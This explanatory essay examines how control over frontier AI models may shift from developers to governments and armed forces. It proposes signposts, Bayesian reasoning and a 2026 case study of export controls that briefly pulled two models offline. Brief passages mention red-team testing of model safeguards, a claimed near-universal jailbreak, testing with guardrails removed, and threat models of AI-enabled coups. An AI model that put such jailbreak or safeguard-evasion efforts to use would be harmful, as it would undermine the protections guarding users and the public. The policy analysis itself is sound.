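# Signs that power over AI is moving from developers to states or armed forces

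## Who decides about an AI model: developer, state or armed forces

Private companies build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models, and until recently they also made nearly all the decisions about which models to build, who gets them and what they may do. A government can take over those decisions by buying the company. It can also leave the shareholders in place and use orders, licences and contracts until the company has little of importance left to decide. Outsiders find this second route hard to follow because no sale takes place and the company keeps its name and staff. They have to rely on signposts, which are events chosen in advance and visible from outside that make it more or less likely that decisions are passing from a developer to a state or its armed forces.

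A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train the model, a developer starts with more or less random weights, feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the output. Once training ends, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer can keep the weights secret, give some users limited access, or let everybody download them. Nobody can recall weights after a public release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

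Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available at the time. According to the National Law Review, California's statute covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers whose yearly revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

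Universities and governments have almost stopped developing notable AI models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute HAI, lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry and one from academia. The research group Epoch AI selected the models, so the list is not a complete count. Hardware production is even more concentrated, with one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, making almost every leading AI chip.

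### Five decision rights

A decision right is the final say over one question about a model. Five questions cover most of what a developer and a government might quarrel over:

- train: whether to build the model at all, and how large
- release: who outside the company gets it, when and in what form
- use: which purposes a given user may put it to
- change or withdraw: whether to retrain it, restrict it or switch it off
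- disclose: who may learn how it works and what tests of it found

Larch is an invented company whose founders own all its shares. It decides to train a new model without asking anyone's permission. Its country's trade ministry, which licenses the release of powerful models, lets Larch sell access over the internet but not publish the weights. The army then buys a copy and installs it on a sealed network, under a contract that permits any lawful purpose. Larch still writes the rules for its ordinary customers, but a general writes them for use inside the army. A month later, Larch finds a fault and releases a corrected version. The public gets it the same day, but the army keeps the old version until it chooses to replace it. When Larch's researchers want to publish the results of the army's tests, the security service classifies them.

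The founders still own what they owned at the start. Larch still makes the decisions about training, but the ministry decides on release, and the security service decides whether to disclose the army's tests. Control over how the model is used and changed is now split between Larch and the army, depending on the copy. The model may therefore have no single controller.

Where the weights are stored matters as much as the contract. If the army had rented the model on Larch's servers, Larch could have switched it off whatever the contract said. Developers and armed forces do negotiate over this kind of technical control. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reported that OpenAI let the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes" but got it to accept OpenAI's own technical limits, including a program that screens each request and refuses those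 that cross the company's lines.

### Ownership, control, influence and access

Nationalization, in the ordinary sense, changes the owner. An owner holds legal title to a company's shares or to the model's weights but may still have no say in decisions, as when a state holds a tenth of a company's stock without votes. Control is the final say over a decision. The trade ministry in the Larch story controls release even though it owns nothing. Influence is the ability to shift a decision that somebody else makes, for instance by hinting that they could lose a contract. Access is the ability to run or examine the model.

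Governments have long controlled technologies without owning the companies that develop them. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, gives the example of genetically modified crops in the 1990s. Governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks and who had to prove safety, but they built no rival research programmes and the seed companies stayed private. For AI, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mainly argues that the word "nationalization" obscures the important questions, such as who has custody of a model and who can authorize its release. The essay's material on China supports this, since Beijing can steer private laboratories through registration rules, state purchasing and the allocation of compute, and so has little need to seize them.

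Influence looks just like control as long as everyone agrees, which makes them hard for an observer to tell apart until the company refuses. If what it refused happens anyway, the company did not have the final say. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) defines power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable the other's actions. This covers both influence and control, which suits the paper's aim of mapping how the two sides strengthen and weaken each other, but it is too broad for detecting a transfer of power. A ministry that persuades a company not to release a model has used power in this sense, but the company still has the right to decide.

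Access to models can also give a government influence over developers. A US executive order of June 2026 opened a voluntary channel through which developers give the federal government their strongest models up to 30 days early. An essay in the Cairo Review classes this as access without formal control, since the order rejects licensing. The same essay relays reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access from them, and a company that believes this is not entirely free to refuse.

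### Civilian agencies and the chain of command

The state's power over AI can also be divided between civilian agencies and the armed forces. A civilian agency works through rules, permits and orders to companies, which can usually contest those orders in court. In the armed forces, orders pass down a chain of command from the head of government to the officer using the system. A supplier is outside that chain. It can refuse to sell or write conditions into the contract, but it cannot overrule a military order. A country could therefore give a civilian regulator full authority over AI releases and its armed forces no special say over AI, or do the reverse.

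The distinction matters for safety as well as for classification. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, predicts in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that governments will increasingly run the most powerful systems in fields where only they may act, such as the military, policing and intelligence. In the extreme case, a commander could use military AI to seize the country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. It warns that both company executives and government officials could demand exclusive access to the best systems on grounds of security or productivity.

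In the United States, civilian and military authority overlap. The president both heads the civilian agencies and commands the armed forces, and the National Security Agency does intelligence work but belongs to the defence department. To tell whether a decision is civilian or military, an observer often has to find out which office signed the order and under which law.

### Why the balance might shift between stages

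The usual argument for expecting a transfer starts from what each side has that the other lacks. Early on, the scarce thing is skill. Few people know how to train a frontier model, they work for companies, and an official who cannot tell what the next model will do is badly placed to write an order about it. Kim contrasts this with ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The US Defense Department paid for it and federal agencies defined its protocols, so the state was already inside the technology when commercial firms arrived. Private firms built the foundations of today's AI with private money, and governments lost sight of where it was going along with their influence over it. (The firms, she adds, do not fully understand their systems' capabilities either.)

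States have law, money and force at every stage of AI development, but they have more reason to use them as models become more capable. Compelling a company that makes a chatbot would bring a government lawsuits, frightened investors and departing engineers, with little benefit. Once the company's model can find vulnerabilities in a rival's military networks, the benefit is much greater. Meanwhile, the developer has grown and needs more from the state, including permits, electricity, chips and protection from foreign spies. Singh and Reuel count the power to cut companies off from electricity and semiconductors among the strongest restrictions a state can impose, though the threat to cut off electricity is most direct where the state runs the grid.

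*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments predictably take control of the strategic applications of technology with both civilian and military uses, and leave the underlying science alone. It compares AI to nuclear technology, but that is an awkward precedent for a transfer of control from developers to states, because the American government ran the bomb programme from the start and no private developer had to hand it over. The paper also acknowledges that model weights, unlike nuclear capability, can spread across the world within hours. If a state takes control late, some copies may already be beyond its reach.

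A serious objection to the argument that power is moving to states is that a state that comes to need AI also comes to need the few companies that make it. If an army rebuilt its planning around one supplier's model, switching would take years, and the supplier would know it. If the model were closed, the army's own experts could not fully inspect it. Singh and Reuel suggest that global companies could deter strict oversight in Singapore, where the technology industry produced 17.7% of national output in 2024, merely by threatening to leave. However, Singapore is a small state dealing largely with foreign firms, whereas most of the leading developers are subject to US courts.

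The Cairo Review draws the opposite conclusion from the same dependence, arguing that once frontier models become central to cyber operations or targeting, the state will demand assured access and the right to override the supplier. Either outcome is possible, and the result probably depends on how easily the state can replace a supplier. A defence ministry can risk a dispute if it has three competing vendors and the weights on its own machines, but not if it rents a single model from one company's servers. Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from several providers as a guard against coups, which would also protect their bargaining position. A large defence contract alone is weak evidence of which side is gaining power.

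### Soft nationalization

In 2024 the researchers Cheng and Katzke used the term "soft nationalization" for the gradual version of this process, in which a government increases its control of AI companies through many policy tools without taking full ownership of them. They distinguished it from total nationalization, which turns a private company into a public asset under full state ownership. They argued that the US government will tighten its control as capabilities grow, adding tools as events seem to demand them, because private American laboratories lead the field, advanced AI will affect national security, and the government puts military and technological superiority near the top of its priorities. They listed thirteen sets of tools in four groups, each running from mild to severe.

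| Group | A mild tool | A severe tool | Decision rights most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management and governance | Regular inspections | Merging laboratory teams into a federal agency | All five, at the severe end |
| Operational control | Reports on large training runs | A state agency as sole distributor | Train, release, use |
| Security and containment | Cybersecurity standards | Classified research; a federal off switch | Disclose, change or withdraw |
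| Finance and ownership | A special tax | Purchase of the whole company | None until the state gains votes or a veto |

Cheng and Katzke thought total nationalization unlikely for several reasons. Policymakers would fear that it would slow American innovation by removing competitors and incentives, and since the 1980s the US government has tended to prefer private enterprise. Nationalization would also be hard to carry out. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories were so entangled with the rest of the business that separating one would set off a legal and political fight. Above all, the government could probably get what it wanted more cheaply by combining less drastic measures.

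That last reason is the strongest, because a government that can get what it needs through an order or a licence has little cause to buy a company. A preference for free markets may not survive a crisis, and the entanglement argument fits Google better than it fits a company whose main business is AI. Cheng and Katzke do allow for exceptions. In one of their scenarios, set in 2035, the government buys a biotechnology start-up outright because the company's AI technique has made bioweapons easy to design. A small company with one dangerous method is far easier to absorb than Google.

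Early readers objected that the term is too broad. Most American industries are subject to inspections and many depend on government contracts, yet nobody calls them nationalized. Cheng and Katzke conceded this for many of the individual tools. The term fits better when a combination of tools takes away the company's final say on something important.

### The case for a single government project

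Others, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, expect or recommend something closer to the Manhattan Project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three ways such a project could arise in the United States: the government could nationalize existing developers, start its own project or form a partnership with companies. One motive it gives is that advanced AI might otherwise threaten the state's monopoly on violence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that a government project might be the better way to build AI of general human ability, but added, as Kahn reported, that it did not look very likely on the current trajectory.

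Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) rejects three arguments that centralization is inevitable. One is that training may become so expensive that only one project can afford it. Forethought answers that a second developer can still make money if revenues exceed twice the cost of training. For example, if training hypothetically costs each developer $100 billion and two developers split a $250 billion market equally, each takes in $125 billion, which is more than it spent on training. If competition pushes prices down a lot, however, the second developer may fail. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly.

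Another argument is that self-improving AI could put the leading project too far ahead for any rival to challenge. Forethought takes this danger seriously but thinks governments could limit it, for example by requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Forethought also agrees that the government will want heavy involvement for national security reasons, but says defence contracts and partnerships can provide it without a merger.

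*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how frontier AI development could be combined into one project without the state seizing private developers. A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would get priority access to the most advanced chips, and perhaps eventually exclusive access. Private developers would then join it, reducing the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. The plan would not ban private training runs, but a company that stayed outside could be left without the chips to train a frontier model.

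## What makes an event a leading or a lagging sign

A state can gain control of frontier AI in several ways, which leave different signs at different times. Economists have a similar difficulty with recessions, which they often recognise only months after the start. They have spent some ninety years working out which statistics change first.

### Before, during and after

A leading signpost appears before a decision right passes to the state, a coincident one appears as part of the transfer, and a lagging one appears afterwards. The *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* (2001), published by the Conference Board, a business research group, sorts economic statistics in a similar way. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, measure economic activity itself and so define the business cycle. Leading indicators, such as weekly working hours and housing permits, tend to turn earlier,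 and lagging indicators, such as the average length of unemployment, turn later.

In this tradition, an indicator also needs a track record. The Conference Board puts a statistic through six tests, including consistent timing over past cycles, an economic reason for that timing and prompt publication. It concedes that no single series fully passes all six. Combining series helps, but false alarms remain. By one rule of thumb, three monthly falls in a row in the leading index are a warning of recession. The handbook's table lists 13 such runs between 1959 and 2000. Four were not followed by a recession within a year, and two began in the month the economy peaked, too late to serve as a warning.

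In December 2022, The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* projected a recession starting around the turn of the year. None had come by February 2024, when The Conference Board withdrew its forecast, even though its index had decades of monthly data behind it. A list of signs about AI deserves less trust than that index, because nobody has a comparable record of past transfers of power to check it against.

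Lagging indicators help to separate a real turn from a blip in the earlier data, and they can also warn of the next turn. For example, the ratio of the coincident index to the lagging one turned down eight to eleven months before the business-cycle peaks from 1970 to 1990, according to The Conference Board. In the invented case of Larch, the trade ministry licenses the company's releases. If Larch dissolved the team that used to decide on releases, this would confirm that the ministry had taken over that decision. It would also give observers a reason to look harder at the decisions Larch still makes.

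### Signposts and assumptions

The word "signpost" comes from a planning method that Dewar, Builder and colleagues developed for the US Army at the research organisation RAND and described in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and ask which events could break them within the planning period. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption becoming more or less safe. According to a later RAND book on the method, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), unwelcome surprises often come from assumptions leaders had forgotten they were making.

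For example, in the 1980s the oil company Shell was considering a very expensive platform in the Troll gas field, an investment that assumed gas prices would hold. Prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit Soviet suppliers to 35% of the oil and gas market, and that agreement depended on bad relations with Moscow. Shell's planners therefore looked for Soviet politicians and economists who might open the country up. The people they picked out included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, and in 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. This was an early sign because it was several causal steps removed from the price of gas.

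Most signposts are less conclusive. An Army workshop imagined a world in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. One UN intervention would be consistent with that world, but Dewar and colleagues thought that even seven in a row would leave room for doubt. They advise treating each intervention as supporting evidence, to be weighed against contrary instances. Participants fairly easily named signs of new weapons, such as demonstrations and deployments, but could not find any single incident that would confirm the political change. A transfer of power over AI is mostly a political change, so observers should expect the same difficulty.

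### Other explanations for the same event

Intelligence analysts also ask how else an event might have come about, a step that planners can miss. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book written for the CIA, Heuer (1999) uses the term "diagnosticity" for how well evidence separates competing explanations. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to show which illness they have. Similarly, a large defence contract does little to show that an army is taking control of an AI developer, because armies also sign such contracts with suppliers they have no wish to control.

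The book's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* advises analysts to ask what they would expect to see, and not to see, if each explanation were true. It also advises them to write down in advance which events would change their minds, because people easily explain away an awkward event once it has happened.

Heuer's full procedure has less support than his central idea. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the procedure on 50 British analysts, who estimated how likely a detainee was to belong to each of four fictional tribes. They were given the relative size of each tribe and twelve clues, such as language and age. Those trained in the procedure judged the usefulness of the clues better than the others, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate.

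Mandel and colleagues see two faults in the procedure. It doesn't require analysts to consider how common each possibility was to begin with, and its scoring counts only the evidence against a hypothesis. A hypothesis with four strong points for it and one strong point against therefore ranks below a hypothesis with almost nothing for it and one mild point against. This criticism doesn't undermine diagnosticity, but ordinary probability theory combines the evidence better.

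Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warnings of attack for the US defence department for 30 years, explains in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) why troop movements are usually better evidence than diplomacy. A country has to ready its forces before it attacks, but it doesn't have to make speeches or recall its ambassador. The best signs of a transfer are likewise steps that the state cannot skip. An army that wants to run Larch's model on its own sealed network must obtain the weights and enough hardware, whatever anyone says in public.

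### Five tests for a signpost

Together, these traditions suggest five tests.

- Precise threshold: two observers with the same facts would agree on whether the event has happened. "The ministry refuses Larch a release licence" passes, while "pressure on Larch is growing" fails.
- Visibility from outside: a person with no security clearance and no friends at the company can learn of the event soon after it happens.
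- Likelihood ratio: the event appears more often when a transfer is coming than when none is, and the ratio gives how many times more often.
- Lead time: enough time passes between the event becoming visible and the transfer for somebody to respond.
- Reversibility: the observer knows who could undo the event, how easily, and what would show that they had done so.

Some shifts of power are easier to reverse than others. Suppose an emergency order gives the ministry control over Larch's releases for 90 days. If the order lapses, the decision returns to Larch, and an observer who counted the order as a shift of power to the state has to remove it from the list. But if the army has copied the weights, Larch has no practical way to get the copies back without the army's cooperation. A reversible event can still be a good sign, but the observer needs to set a second threshold in advance for what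 would cancel it.

### Evidence of a transfer and the transfer itself

Suppose the trade ministry does not yet license releases, and it hires forty engineers to review AI models. No decision right has moved, since Larch can still release what it likes. But a ministry that planned to license releases would need such people, so the hiring is evidence of such a plan. A law that lets the ministry refuse a release does transfer the decision right. From the day it takes effect, the ministry has the final say, even if it approves the next ten models. An observer can then confirm the transfer without inference, by checking when the law starts, which models it covers, and whether a court has suspended it.

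One event can be a lagging sign for one decision right and a leading sign for another. The licensing law transfers the decision on release, and it may also be a leading sign for the decision on use, because a ministry that can delay a release can demand conditions about customers in return for approving it. Every signpost should therefore specify the decision right it concerns. Otherwise a list will fill up with events that are themselves the transfer, and these will look like perfect predictors of it.

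### What one sign does to a probability

As an illustration, imagine 1,000 situations in which a developer has the right to make some decision, and in 100 of them the state will take that right within two years. An observer who knows nothing else should put the chance of a transfer at 10%, which is the prior.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 situations like the observer's end in a transfer of power over AI. A sign that appears in 60% of those 100 cases and 30% of the other 900 appears in 60 and 270 cases, or 330 in total. Seeing it raises the probability of a transfer from 10% to about 18% (60 out of 330). Another sign also appears in 60% of the cases that end in a transfer but in only 5% of the others, which makes 60 and 45 cases. Seeing that sign instead raises the probability to about 57% (60 out of 105).

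Odds make the arithmetic shorter. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and the rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

With a ratio of 2 the odds become 2 to 9, and with a ratio of 12 they become 12 to 9.

| Sign appears in coming transfers | Sign appears in other cases | Likelihood ratio | Probability if the sign appears | Probability if it does not |
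|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% | 6% |
| 60% | 15% | 4 | 31% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 12 | 57% | 4% |

All three signs appear in 60% of transfers and differ only in how often they appear when no transfer is coming. That second rate is harder to find, because historians write about the companies that a government took over and seldom about those that received a stern letter and were then left alone. An observer who studied only the takeovers would learn the 60% but have to guess the second rate. Guessing 5% when the truth is 15% would put the chance of a transfer, once the sign has appeared, at 57% instead of 31%.

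The prior matters just as much. If transfers were rarer and the prior were 2%, the strongest sign in the table would raise it to only about 20%. Two people can agree on how strong a sign is and still disagree about the danger because their priors differ.

### Several signs from one policy push

Multiplying the ratios when several signs appear can be misleading. Suppose that in a single month a minister attacks Larch in a speech, inspectors visit its offices, and the government announces a new reporting rule. Each event, taken alone, has a ratio of 2. Multiplying gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which would raise the 10% to 47%.

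The multiplication is valid only if seeing one sign doesn't make the others more likely, both among cases where a transfer is coming and among cases where none is. That condition fails here because all three events came from one decision. After a foreign cyberattack, the head of government told every ministry to look tough on AI. If such a push always produces all three events, an observer who has seen the first learns nothing more from the second and third, and the probability stays at 18%.

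Suppose, more realistically, that once one event has occurred, each further one follows in 90% of cases where a transfer is coming and 80% of cases where it is not. Each further event then has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. All three together have a ratio of about 2.5, which brings the probability to 22%, less than half the result of treating the events as independent.

Intelligence services are familiar with the mistake of treating related reports as independent evidence. Grabo calls it false confirmation when reports that seem independent come from a single source, and Heuer's chapter *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence* warns that many related reports may be worth no more than one. The remedy is to group signs by the decision that produced them, count each group roughly once, and look for signs from people who took no part in that decision.

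Several signs moving together are stronger evidence when they come from many separate sources. The Conference Board describes a recession rule that requires both a steep six-month fall in its leading index and a decline in more than half of the index's ten components. The rule signaled all six recessions between 1960 and 2000, though sometimes only as they began, and it gave one clear false alarm and two borderline ones. Those components reflect decisions by thousands of separate employers, builders and investors, whereas ten announcements about AI can all come from a single cabinet meeting.

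### Threats that nobody carries out

Suppose a minister tells an AI developer to hand over its release decisions or face a ban. The ban may never come because the developer gives in, or because the minister loses interest or was bluffing, like the bank robber with an unloaded gun whom Dewar and colleagues use to illustrate a misleading signal. These cases can look the same from outside, because observers see only a threat followed by nothing. An observer has to record the threat, the developer's response and the state's action as separate events, and check whether the developer later did what the minister wanted.

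Repeated threats also lose credibility. Hitler postponed his attack on Western Europe several times in the winter of 1939–40, often at the last minute. Informants' warnings were correct when given, but people believed each new one less as the predicted dates passed. According to Grabo, neither the French nor the Dutch alerted their forces for the attack that came on 10 May 1940. If a minister makes a threat that comes to nothing, that is a reason to give the minister's next threat less weight, but a poor reason to ignore a ministry that is hiring staff and drafting orders.

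### Secrecy that hides the later signs

The early steps towards a transfer, such as speeches, bills and budget requests, mostly happen in public, but later steps may be secret. An observer who has been following the signs may then see them stop and conclude that the danger has passed just as it becomes acute.

The absence of a sign is weaker evidence against a coming transfer when observers would probably have missed the sign anyway. In the table, the probability of a transfer falls from 10% to about 4% if the strongest sign does not appear. But suppose the state conceals nine in ten of the cases in which the sign precedes a transfer. Outsiders then see the sign before only 6% of transfers, compared with 5% of other cases, so seeing it tells them little, and not seeing it lowers the probability only to 9.9%.

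*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives the example of India's 1998 nuclear tests. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. But a country that meant to test and wanted to avoid foreign pressure would have hidden its preparations, so the lack of evidence should not have reassured anyone. New secrecy can itself be a sign, for example when a laboratory stops publishing its test results, but it is a weak one in AI because companies also keep secrets from competitors. Laws that allow a state to impose secrecy on AI research make any list of signs less reliable in its later stages.

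### Officials and companies who manage appearances

Companies and governments both have reasons to misdescribe who is in charge. A company may exaggerate its independence to keep foreign customers and uneasy staff, or exaggerate its closeness to the government to win contracts. An official may call a demand voluntary to avoid a lawsuit, or present a company's own choice as obedience. Heuer's *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* found that deception seldom fails when it fits what its target already believes, because people find ways to fit awkward facts to their expectations. For example, someone convinced that the state already runs the AI companies will treat every denial as a cover story.

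Signposts can make this worse once officials know about them. If journalists watch for written orders, a minister can telephone instead. The best protection is to rate each sign by how easily somebody could fake or hide it and how much they would gain. Statements usually rate poorly. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives Saddam Hussein's public statement no weight in a worked example about whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993, because he could have promised either course and taken the other. Expensive and disruptive acts rate better, because a state that moves hundreds of engineers and rebuilds a data centre to military standards is probably not doing it for show.

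### Strong signs that come too late

A likelihood ratio doesn't measure how much time is left to respond. If soldiers arrive at Larch's data centre with an order to copy the weights, a transfer is almost certainly under way, and the ratio might be in the thousands, but Larch may have only an hour to respond. Grabo separates strategic warning, which arrives early enough for countermeasures, from tactical warning, which comes when an attack has started or nobody can call it off.

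Warning time starts on the day outsiders learn of the event. Suppose a ministry signs an order twelve weeks before it takes effect but waits five weeks to publish it. That leaves seven weeks. If a court needs ten weeks to hear a challenge, the warning has failed for anyone who hoped to stop the order. It may still help a hospital that relies on Larch's model and can find another supplier in six weeks. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) therefore places the results of warning on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. Sometimes no amount of warning helps. Grabo gives the example of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, whose outcome the defenders could not have changed.

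Earlier signs tend to be weaker evidence of a transfer of power. At an early stage, the state has taken only steps that would also serve many other policies, and most of those steps don't lead to a transfer. The steps that only a transfer requires come near the end. Whether a particular sign of a shift in AI is an exception depends on the evidence about that sign.

Weak early signs can still justify precautions that would do little harm if they proved unnecessary. Grabo judged that the US Navy would probably have dispersed its fleet if, in early December 1941, anyone had put the probability of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor at even 10%. The hospital might reasonably negotiate a standby contract with a second supplier when the probability reaches 18%, but wait until it is closer to 57% before paying to move its systems.

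## Government power over the release of a model

Release authority is the final say over a model's release. It is the easiest of the five decision rights to track because a release has a date, a set of customers and usually a public announcement. A government can acquire this authority gradually.

| Grade | What the government can do | Fact that marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn of a release in advance | The developer files a dated report, then releases on its own schedule |
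| Testing by invitation | Examine the model if the developer agrees | A signed agreement exists, and developers without one release freely |
| Expected testing | Make refusal costly without forbidding it | Every leading developer submits its models, or one that refuses loses something it would have kept |
| Delay | Postpone a release | A finished model stays back because an official asked for or ordered it |
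| Veto | Stop or reverse a release | The company withholds or withdraws a model against its stated wishes, under an order with no end date |

The developer still decides whether to release a model when the government only receives notice or when testing is by invitation. Expected testing gives the government influence, because the developer may refuse but will face consequences. Delay is harder to classify. A company that holds a model back at an official's request keeps the right to decide, at least formally, while a company under an order loses that right for as long as the order lasts.

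In 2026 the US government reached most of these grades within a few months, but not in order. The Commerce Department announced new testing agreements on 5 May and forced two models off the market 38 days later, on 12 June. The White House did not finish its rules for routine testing until August. Milder measures therefore do not always come first or give a long warning of stricter ones.

### Testing by agreement

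The Commerce Department tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Earlier agreements gave the institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

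The May agreements added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a report that some officials wanted first access to new models but not the power to block their release. Particle.news' *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand* reported that CAISI planned to test versions with the guardrails removed and had renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to match the administration's directives.

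Officials who test a model without its safeguards learn what it can do in a form the public never sees, but they gain no say over its release. A government that only wanted to know what was coming would sign the same testing agreements as one that planned to license models, so the agreements are weak evidence that power is moving to the state. The testing does help the government build a staff that can assess models, which a licensing agency would need.

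The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 model three days after its launch, despite weeks of testing beforehand. Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, and they had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a review process for the strongest models.

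They first had to develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold score. A model that scores above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". Hacking ability is the only criterion in the order, so a model that was dangerous only because of the information it could provide about biology would not qualify.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that it was unusual to give this job to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian standards body. Because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, and the public cannot comment on a draft as it could with an ordinary federal rule.

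The order then describes a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". Press accounts often describe this as 30 days before public release, but the public may get access later than the partners do. An unsigned draft had set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

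The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. This involves the government more directly in the release decision than the testing does, because the government helps decide who the first customers are.

Finally, under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from using that section as the legal basis for a licence, but it doesn't forbid a licence under another law. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing authority intact, including export control, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

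### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The letter did not require a worldwide shutdown, but the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off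 both models for everybody that evening.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply with the directive but disagreed with it. The company argued that a narrow flaw in its safeguards did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

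The law firm Mayer Brown analysed the letter's two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

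According to Mayer Brown, the department stretched both grounds. It had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. Nobody had previously used a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to require licences for every foreigner. The firm still thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave some basis for the claimed risk.

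A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. The department withdrew the controls 18 days after imposing them, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

### The terms of the return

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

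In the meantime, Anthropic had trained and added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that had alarmed the government. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases but also wrongly blocked ordinary programming work more often.

The company also made promises that extend beyond the two models. It will give officials expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and have its technical staff work alongside government testers. It will also warn officials about serious misuse, show them its threat reports before publication, and set aside computing capacity for government testing and research. Some of this continued existing work, so not all of it resulted from the June order.

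Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw Lutnick's letter of 30 June, reported that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. In the letter, the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments".

### Why the government acted

The first letter gave no details, and accounts of the motive differ. Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, including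 some of its competitors', so anyone with the Amazon report could check.

Officials may have considered more than Amazon's report. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that on 9 June a leader of the British institute's testing team had claimed "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, a technique that would defeat its safeguards across many kinds of request. It was unclear whether this claim influenced Washington. At the end of the month, Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

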